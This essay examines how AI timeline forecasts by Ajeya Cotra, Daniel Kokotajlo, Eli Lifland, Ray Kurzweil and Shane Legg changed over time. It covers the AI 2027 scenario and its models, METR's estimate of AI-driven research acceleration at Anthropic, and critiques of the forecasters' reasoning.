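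Cotra wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020 that her estimates were "very much in flux". She told AXRP that algorithmic progress was the weakest of the three trends, and that she had more or less made up the points at which it would level off. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later singled out the rate of algorithmic progress as the input that proved most wrong.

### The revision of August 2022

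In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She now gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her median was about 2040, the earliest she had considered plausible in 2020.

She gave seven reasons for moving earlier, roughly in order of importance, and some weaker ones for moving later. They fall into four kinds.

| Cause | Direction | Kind |
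|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough for TAI | Earlier | Lower bar for TAI |
| The first transformative systems need not learn new skills efficiently | Earlier | Further thought |
| A scaled-up language model deserves its own anchor | Earlier | Further thought |
| Investment and research speed up as AI becomes useful | Earlier | Further thought |
| Deep learning continued to improve with scale | Earlier | New evidence |
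| Some benchmarks rose faster than forecasters expected | Earlier | New evidence |
| Computation per dollar in 2020 was nearly ten times too low | Earlier | Correction of an error |
| Large models need more training data than she had assumed | Later | New evidence |
| Companies had found few valuable uses for language models | Later | New evidence |

In 2020 Cotra pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough. For example, if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made their field ten times faster would cut that to one year. She still defined transformative AI by its economic effect, but she had lowered her estimate of how capable an AI must be to produce that effect. One reader objected that researchers are often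 short of computation as well as labour, and that the benchmark gains she cited had come mainly from simple methods run at great scale. If so, automating the researchers would speed up progress by less than she assumed.

The next reason followed from the lower bar. In 2020 Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn complex skills as quickly as a person does. Training for that ability would require long horizons, because each data point would be an entire course of learning, and this raised her median horizon to several hours. By 2022 she had decided that a system could speed up AI research without this ability, though she reported little evidence that training for it had come to require less compute.

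That made short horizons more plausible, so she added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Such a model has a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for her old short-horizon anchor, so training it would take about one-thirtieth as much compute. She had considered this possibility in 2020 but given it less attention. She had also simply extrapolated trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. She now expected these trends to steepen as profitable AI products attracted more investment and AI systems did some of the research themselves.

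The mistake about computation per dollar had three parts. Cotra had based her price on the V100, an Nvidia chip about to be superseded by the A100, which was two to three times as powerful per dollar. She had used a rental price two to three times higher than large companies pay. She had also assumed that developers use a third of a chip's capacity, but the figure had since risen to about half. Together, these errors understated computation per dollar by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. The model's three trends combined increase computing power, adjusted for algorithms, by that much in roughly three years, so this correction alone could explain a substantial part of the ten-year move.

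The correction was partly foreseeable. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote passages from the 2020 report in which Cotra mentions the A100's greater power and calls her hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates. But part of the correction reflects developers getting better at using their chips after she wrote the report.

Some of the new evidence pointed to later dates. In 2020 Cotra had assumed that training data should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. The Chinchilla study, published by DeepMind in 2022, found that the two should grow in proportion, so a model of her chosen size would need more data and cost more to train. Several readers thought she had drawn the wrong conclusion, because a more efficient way to train models ought to bring TAI closer. Chinchilla makes TAI more expensive if it requires a brain-sized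 model, but cheaper if it requires a certain level of performance. Her other reason for expecting later dates, the lack of commercial uses, became much weaker when OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months after her post.

### How strong the reasons had to be

Cotra checked the size of her revision with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable some evidence is if a statement is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this ratio to give the new odds. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% (odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.18) to 35% (odds of 0.35/0.65, or 0.54), which multiplied the odds by 3.05. Her observations and further thinking since 2020 therefore had to be about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. For arrival by 2050, where she moved from 50% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5.

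She calculated the ratio from the two probabilities, so it describes the revision without justifying it. But it helps show that deep learning's continued success can explain little of the change. Her 2020 model gave an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of the time would eventually produce a transformative model. Even if two years of progress had made that certain, her 15% would have risen only to 15/0.8, or just under 19%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. To explain the whole revision, the benchmark surprises, whose weight she said she was unsure of, would have had to add a further factor of 2.3.

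Cotra's four top-ranked reasons for moving her forecast from 2050 to 2040, including a lower bar for transformative AI, came from thinking further rather than from new evidence. Conservation of expected evidence does not cover revisions of that kind, so the move is a poor measure of how much the speed of AI progress had surprised her.

Readers also found the shape of the new forecast odd. Cotra wrote that her probability rose from 10% in about 2026 to 60% in about 2050. Combined with her other figures, this gives an increase of only five percentage points between 2026 and 2030, then 20 points in the six years to 2036, and ten points in the whole of the 2040s. One reader suggested moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028. Cotra defended the later slowdown on the grounds that developers were increasing their spending quickly from a low base and could not continue at the same rate if the boom had not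 produced TAI by the 2040s or 2050s. The probability she gave to later dates thus depended partly on the chance that the spending boom would run out before TAI arrived, which later evidence could make more or less likely.

While Cotra moved her dates earlier, other forecasters' estimates implied later ones. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, a title earned through accuracy in earlier contests. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost about $35 million by the end of 2024, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion by 2025. Hadshar and the institute put the tournament's forecasts for hardware, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and left the rest unchanged. The probability of TAI fell to about 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. Some of the tournament's forecasts were already wrong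 by 2023, though they were made two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date. Her 2020 figures may have been too conservative overall, but using forecasts from a panel chosen largely for accuracy would have made her dates later still.

### Arrival dates since 2022

Cotra's later statements continue in the same direction, although she rarely used the same milestone twice.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
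|---|---|---|
| 2020 | TAI | 15% by 2036; median about 2050 |
| August 2022 | TAI | 15% by 2030; 35% by 2036; median about 2040; 60% by 2050 |
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | Median about 2036 |
| About the start of 2025 | AI makes AI research much faster | 25% by 2028; median 2031 or 2032 |
| January 2026 | Near-full automation of AI research | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI, in her own similar definition | 5% by the end of 2026 |
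| February 2026 | AI beats the best humans at any remote computer task | Early 2030s |

The November 2023 figure comes from Cotra's written dialogue with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI. Her median was 13 years away, between Kokotajlo's four and Erdil's 40. In a later comment thread, she put her median one to two years after that of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which implies 2031 or 2032.

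A reader compared these dates with the 2020 model. Cotra now gave 25% by 2028, compared with the model's 5.2%, and 50% by 2031 or 2032, compared with between 9.1% and 10.6%. Both probabilities rose roughly fivefold, and a rational forecaster should think an increase that large at most 20% likely in advance.

The 2020 figures are probabilities of being able to afford a training run, which would come before TAI. The model's implied probabilities of TAI were therefore lower, so the comparison understates the increase. But the newer milestone is easier to reach than TAI, which has the opposite effect. Greenblatt thought the harder milestone would take about two years longer. With that adjustment, Cotra's median becomes 2033 or 2034. The 2020 model gave a probability of roughly 12% to 14% by then, so the increase shrinks to about fourfold.

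Her probability for 2026 hardly changed, even though her median moved several years earlier. In 2022 she gave about a 10% chance of TAI by roughly 2026, assuming that automating most of AI research would bring it about. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year. The milestones are not identical, and the 2022 figure was the one readers considered too high. Even so, anyone who followed only her medians would have overestimated how far her whole distribution had shifted.

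### Her forecasts for 2026

Cotra also predicts what AI will be able to do within a year. These forecasts test how well she reads current trends, but an error in one does not imply any particular change in her predicted date for AGI.

Cotra's predictions for 2025 missed in both directions, which simple underestimation of AI would not explain. She reported that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast. She also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion by December 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion. Part of that miss may be due to a starting figure that was too low.

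She predicted $110 billion for December 2026, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She described this as a roughly fivefold rise, although it is about 3.6 times the 2025 figure. Her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon had a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

In early March, Cotra conceded on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that the 24-hour median was too low. She guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if METR could still measure it. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was not strong evidence by itself, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But METR's test set had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Other AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months.

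Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect faster growth. A month-long project can be divided among several people fairly well, while a one-hour debugging job can't usefully be split. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of almost any length by splitting them up. She doubted that this would fully work, because people who divide up a project still need to understand it as a whole.

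The error barely changed her forecast for the full automation of AI research. After January, other forecasters told her that her 10% probability of this happening by the end of the year seemed high. In March she again thought 10% was about right, even though her guess for the year-end time horizon had more than quadrupled.

In January she had also listed ten tasks, two in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. In August she scored the tasks in Planned Obsolescence (2026) as of the 13th, with help from two AI models.

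| Area | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done, but possible by December |
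| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

By then, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with computer-checked proofs. But several people told Cotra that the agents could not yet explain the work well enough to write the papers unaided. She still leaned towards counting the last entry, because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics when she made the forecast.

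Cotra's overall impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The timing roughly supports this. If she was well calibrated, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by 31 December. By 13 August, with about 60% of the period gone, three of the easier tasks were done or probably done, and arguably one of the harder ones. Completing the full expected number by then would have meant progress about 66% faster than forecast, and AI had come close to doing so. The estimate cannot be more precise because there were only ten tasks, and whether several of them were done is a judgement call.

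Cotra did not think the result meant she had to raise her probabilities for the extreme milestones. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI than most work. In January, people whose views she respected had also told her that these probabilities were probably somewhat too high. The faster progress since then may therefore only have brought events closer to her existing forecast.

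## The records of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, authors of the AI 2027 scenario

Cotra's medians have only moved earlier, as far as her changing milestones can be compared. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates earlier until the start of 2025, but then moved them later for much of that year and earlier again in 2026. Anyone who expected their next revision to be earlier would therefore have been wrong for much of 2025.

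### Both series up to January 2026

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians, which it had collected from old posts, comments and survey answers. It found no numerical forecast by Kokotajlo from before 2018, although he had followed the field since about 2013.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Basis | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from 30% by 2040 | – |
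| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from 40% by 2040 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Stated then, for the "point of no return" | – |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Recalled later | – |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | Recalled later | – |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Stated then | – |
| November 2023 to January 2025 | 2027 | Stated several times | No change |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Stated then | Lifland's work on benchmarks |
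| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Stated then | Broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | Stated then | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Stated then | – |

The entries before December 2022 are weak evidence because they consist of inferences, recollections and a figure for a different milestone. The drop to 2027 is better documented, but its cause is unclear. Kokotajlo remembers joining OpenAI in early 2022 with a median of 2029, but according to the project's notes, he joined late that year and his median then dropped. If the notes are right, he may have seen something inside the company that outsiders could not.

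| Date | Lifland's median | Basis | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Recalled later | Similar to Holden Karnofsky's forecast |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Stated then | Fast progress on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Workshop survey | Probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Reported in 2026 | Partly the company of people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Reported in 2026 | Early model results; high scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks |
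| April 2025 | 2031 | Reported in 2026 | The finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Reported in 2026 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Stated then | Interim results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Stated then | The new model, with adjustments |

In 2021, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median AGI dates were about 31 years apart. By April 2025, when they had built a forecast together, the gap was three years. Their later revisions often had the same cause, so a statistical test should not treat their records as independent.

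### The scenario and its forecasting model

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, follows the fictional company OpenBrain as it automates its coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The team wrote it one period at a time, then scrapped the complete draft and started over. Scott Alexander, a co-author who expected AGI somewhat later than Kokotajlo did, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

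The authors also published a model to forecast when a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to an AC but somewhat harder to reach, would arrive. One version extrapolated time horizons at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes in 2025 with a doubling time of four and a half months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half was enough. They split most of their probability about equally between the doubling time staying constant and each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

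The choice of curve changed the date by about three years. If a working year has 2,000 hours, a horizon must double about 16 times to grow from 15 minutes to ten years. At a constant four and a half months per doubling, this takes 73 months, until about 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 37 months, until early 2028. The model then moved both dates earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research.

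The other version, called "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, then added time for each way real engineering is harder than the benchmark. Together the two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might contain mistakes or omissions, and he added a year to get his AGI date of 2031.

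### Why the dates moved later in 2025

Kokotajlo revised his forecast first, saying in February 2025 that the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him to change his median from 2027 to 2028. He added that the argument had probably convinced him because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the early stage of training in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

Lifland first moved his dates later because of faults in the April model. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked through the published code and objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. Each doubling on that curve takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doubling times (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on) add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within 45 months, passing any threshold the forecaster chooses, whatever its starting value.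 A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times lower than the original, and still got a median of 2035. The model also treated the 10% as exactly known, although it was one of the inputs that most affected the result.

The AI 2027 case for acceleration rested partly on the idea that people need fewer new skills to go from week-long projects to year-long ones than from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal objected that an amateur with tutorials can do many week-long jobs, but a year-long job needs experience. The case also relied on the claim that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

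titotal published on 19 June, but Lifland had already put a revised model online on 8 June, so the published critique cannot have prompted all the corrections. titotal had also written to the authors about errors before publishing. The revised versions gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, two years later than in April. Lifland's AGI median moved by the same two years in July.

The revision was foreseeable in the sense that anyone could have found these faults in April by reading the code, without any new information about AI. Lifland had partly foreseen it himself, and his April median of 2030 for a superhuman coder matched the later of the two corrected results. Because he had already allowed for errors in the model, he had reason to change his forecast by less than the model's results changed. The evidence that AI tools slowed programmers may explain why he changed it as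 much as he did.

In December 2025, the group replaced the whole model with the AI Futures Model. Lifland had already moved his forecast from 2033 to 2035 because of the new model's interim results. With his parameters, the model predicted an AC in about mid-2030 and TED-AI in about mid-2036. He thought this six-year gap was too long because the model left out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy. His own medians were early 2032 for an AC and January 2035 for TED-AI, a gap of about three years.

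### How newspapers measured the delay

The *Guardian* measured the delay from the scenario's modal year, under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Washington Post* also compared that mode with the new medians Kokotajlo had posted on social media.

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved two and a half years, from about the middle of 2028 to December 2030. The newspapers started from 2027, which was his mode rather than his median, and that makes the change three and a half years. They were right that he now expected AGI later, but they overstated the change by about 40%.

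The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. Its website had also shown results from Lifland's parameters by default, and the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's after the articles appeared. By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their dates earlier again.

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* contains many dated, numerical predictions, so Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could measure how fast events were following it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they compared actual progress on each measure with the scenario's progress over the same period. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, where 100% means that events are on schedule.

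| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research by the end of 2025 | Above its starting level | About the starting level |

The score for time horizons depended on which version of the forecast the authors used. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as on an erroneous graph the authors had shared. The headline figure also depended on the method of averaging. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the category averages, so the headline figure was near the low end of what their data could support.

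The scenario's takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, fills 2027, which begins 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Even the adjusted start was earlier than Kokotajlo's median at the time for full coding automation, 2029.

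In April he moved his AC median to mid-2028, and the group listed the grading among its supporting reasons. By August the estimated pace was 70–90%. Kokotajlo reasoned that 75% implied an AC in mid-2027 and 60% implied early 2028. He had reached similar dates by other methods, so he moved his forecast only one month earlier than his model's output.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to the work AI does inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon in *AI 2027* was 111 times the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work and 114 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted. Benchmark horizons could therefore match the scenario while AI's usefulness in research fell short of it.

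### The revisions of April and August 2026

In April, Kokotajlo moved his AC median earlier by a little over a year, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their TED-AI medians also moved earlier by about a year and a half, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. The AI Futures Project cited METR's improved time-horizon measurements and results from new models. Both forecasters had previously used a time-horizon doubling time of five and a half months, which Kokotajlo shortened to four months and Lifland to four and a half.

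Kokotajlo revised his date partly because he lowered his estimate of what an AC required. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the necessary horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, which is perhaps a third or more of his revision. He could not have derived this judgement from METR's measurements.

Four months later, Lifland and colleagues added two methods to the time-horizon one. One extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that (uplift − 1), which is zero when AI doesn't help, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an AC at 20. The quantity (uplift − 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings,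 or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The full model allowed for faster growth, and his AC median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance of one arriving after October 2070. All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors took as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust.

### Why METR's report surprised them

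From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Their published measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

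Kokotajlo's August model had given a probability of less than 4% to a 1.7-fold speed-up. The 1.7 comes from METR's estimate of 1.9, with AI credited for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. METR's estimate of 1.4 would imply a speed-up of only about 1.3. The size of the surprise therefore depends a good deal on which estimate one trusts, and outsiders have little basis for choosing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

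The August forecast had assumed that AI was helping researchers much less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much help the METR figure requires. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace means finding algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace requires a larger speedup, perhaps ten times. Informal polls of Anthropic staff gave a figure of 12 times.

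Kokotajlo's August figures imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by November. He thought uplift for research as a whole was lower still.

Kokotajlo also had higher figures available in August. Anthropic's staff surveys had shown coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. With an adjustment for one unusually strong model, this implied that (uplift − 1) was doubling every three and a half months. With a starting uplift of 4 and that doubling time, his simple method would have given an AC in about May 2027, a year earlier than it did. He discounted the surveys because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and he chose a slower doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. METR had also measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, in a study that it thought understated the effect. A discount was reasonable, but METR's later estimate suggests his was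 too large.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Outsiders could have known in August that Anthropic was reporting a significant speed-up, but not how close its estimate was to two.

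Some outsiders had considered the possibility months before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed four explanations for Anthropic's recent progress, including a feedback loop at the company. Todd found two of the others more plausible, one of them apparently a jump in model size, but could not rule out the feedback loop.

### The November forecast and its critics

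Lifland and colleagues published their revision five days after METR's report. They estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although it had been well behind in the February grading. They used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's recent gains in research taste (judging which experiments are worth running) | July or September 2027 |
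| Extrapolate staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the extra speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the August model's simulations that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November | February 2027 |

These dates agree fairly well, but several of the methods rely on the same information from Anthropic. The August methods had also agreed, shortly before evidence arrived that was very unlikely under the model. The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. It comes from the small set of simulations that matched METR's estimate, and in most of these simulations, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later. They could not establish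 why the August model had been wrong.

Lifland changed his view more than Kokotajlo did. In August, his median for an AC was more than three years away. In November, he thought an SAR, which is harder to build, would probably arrive within 14 months.

Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but, by the time of *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had come to think that people were updating too quickly. One reason is that METR had not ruled out computing power for experiments as a major cause of the acceleration. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to give them more computing power. If growth in computing power for experiments had doubled, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast even with no additional help from AI.

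Tadepalli also doubts the reported gains in labour. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so their answers exclude any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

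The most relevant objection for AGI dates is that METR studied the automation of AI research. An SAR might still need years to become a TED-AI if progress in other fields depends on slow real-world data collection. In that case, even a perfectly accurate METR report would justify a much earlier date for an SAR than for a TED-AI. Lifland and colleagues likewise consider an SAR likely in 2027 but put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at only 35–65%.

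Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil in late November. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and he expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil put the chance of such an explosion at about 20%.

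### What extrapolation in January 2025 would have got wrong

In January 2025, a reader might have noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had only ever moved earlier, and expected this to continue. For Kokotajlo, that prediction failed within a month. His next four changes, from February 2025 to January 2026, were all towards later dates. From April 2026 his median moved earlier again, as the reader had expected, but these moves first had to cancel out the previous four. His median was 2027 in January 2025, and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 puts his November 2026 median somewhere near the end of 2027. After almost two years, his median had not clearly moved earlier overall.

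For Lifland, the same prediction succeeded once, in April 2025, and then failed in July and November. A reader who also extrapolated the speed of his revisions would have made a much larger error. His median fell by six years during 2024, from 2038 to 2032. Another six-year fall would have brought it to 2026 by the end of 2025, but it was actually 2035, nine years later. His median then moved earlier in April 2026, and by November the joint forecast put it years earlier than 2032. The reader would therefore have been right about the overall direction, after looking badly wrong for more than a year.

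Kokotajlo's November 2026 view was closer to his January 2025 median of 2027 than to his January 2026 forecast. But a reader who kept the 2027 date throughout would have had to ignore the pretraining slowdown, the faults in the model and a year of progress below the scenario's pace, which were all real evidence for later dates when they appeared.

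## Forecasts that hardly moved: Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

By November 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had arrived at dates around 2027 and 2028 after years of revisions. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg have named dates close to those since about 1999. Their consistency may reflect foresight, or it may mean that they were not responding to evidence. They may also stand out because people have forgotten the forecasters whose dates passed without AGI.

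### Kurzweil's Turing test and Legg's "minimal AGI"

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test in 2029. In the test, a judge holds a typed conversation with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. He repeated the date in 2022 in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, where he recalled that the original forecast had so alarmed Stanford that the university held an international conference. He kept the 2029 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In September 2026, the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he still stood by 2029, and by 2045 for the singularity, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

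The difficulty of the Turing test depends on the judges and how much time they have. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029 under strict rules, with three judges who each interview every candidate for two hours. That is much harder than fooling a casual judge for five minutes. His milestone has therefore been fairly stable, but he gives a single year, not a probability distribution, so we can't tell how his confidence has changed.

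Legg's record contains more numbers. He set out his first distribution in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), an annual review of his predictions, and has returned to the subject several times since.

| Date | Forecast | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2009 | 2025 | Roughly human-level AGI |
| December 2009 | Mode 2025, mean 2028; 90% between 2018 and 2036 | Roughly human-level AGI |
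| 2011, answering a questionnaire | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence |
| December 2011 | Log-normal distribution, mode 2025, mean 2028 | Human-level AGI |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | AI that can do the cognitive things people typically can |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | The same, now called "minimal AGI" |

Legg's headline date moved from 2025 to 2028 in December 2009, although he had not become more pessimistic. He had tried to write down his beliefs more systematically and found that the probability he gave to the 2030s made his mean later than his mode. The 2028 date was his mean at that point, but in the later interviews it is his median.

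Legg's milestone has also become more precise. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI, which covers everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. He would test for minimal AGI by first giving a system thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known. If it passed them all, a team would spend a month or two looking for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot.

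Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so in about 2031 to 2034 if the first date is right. If by "roughly human-level" he meant the full range of human abilities in 2009, his date has slipped by several years, but it has not moved if he meant what a typical person can do. Thephrase fits the second meaning better, though not conclusively.

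The distinction also affects comparisons with other forecasters. TED-AI has to match top human experts, so it is closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI, near the end of 2027, is therefore several years earlier than Legg's date for full AGI, even though their headline dates are similar.

### Extrapolating computer power

Both forecasts start from the growth of computing power. Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, each making 200 calculations per second). He expected a personal computer to match that by about 2020 and allowed roughly another decade for the software, which he thought researchers would develop largely by studying the brain.

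Legg plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years. He predicted about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020, and 10²⁰ before 2030 even if growth slowed somewhat. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

He looked to neuroscience for the algorithms. Leading experts told him that they had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. The cortex was the harder problem, and he doubted that neuroscientists would solve it in time to help. He guessed that machine-learning researchers would produce models powerful enough to do what the cortex does within ten years. *Halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009), a blogger's account of one of his talks, explains why the last step might be sudden. Research groups would develop almost human-level algorithms on petaflop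 computers (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) and then run them on exaflop machines, which are a thousand times faster.

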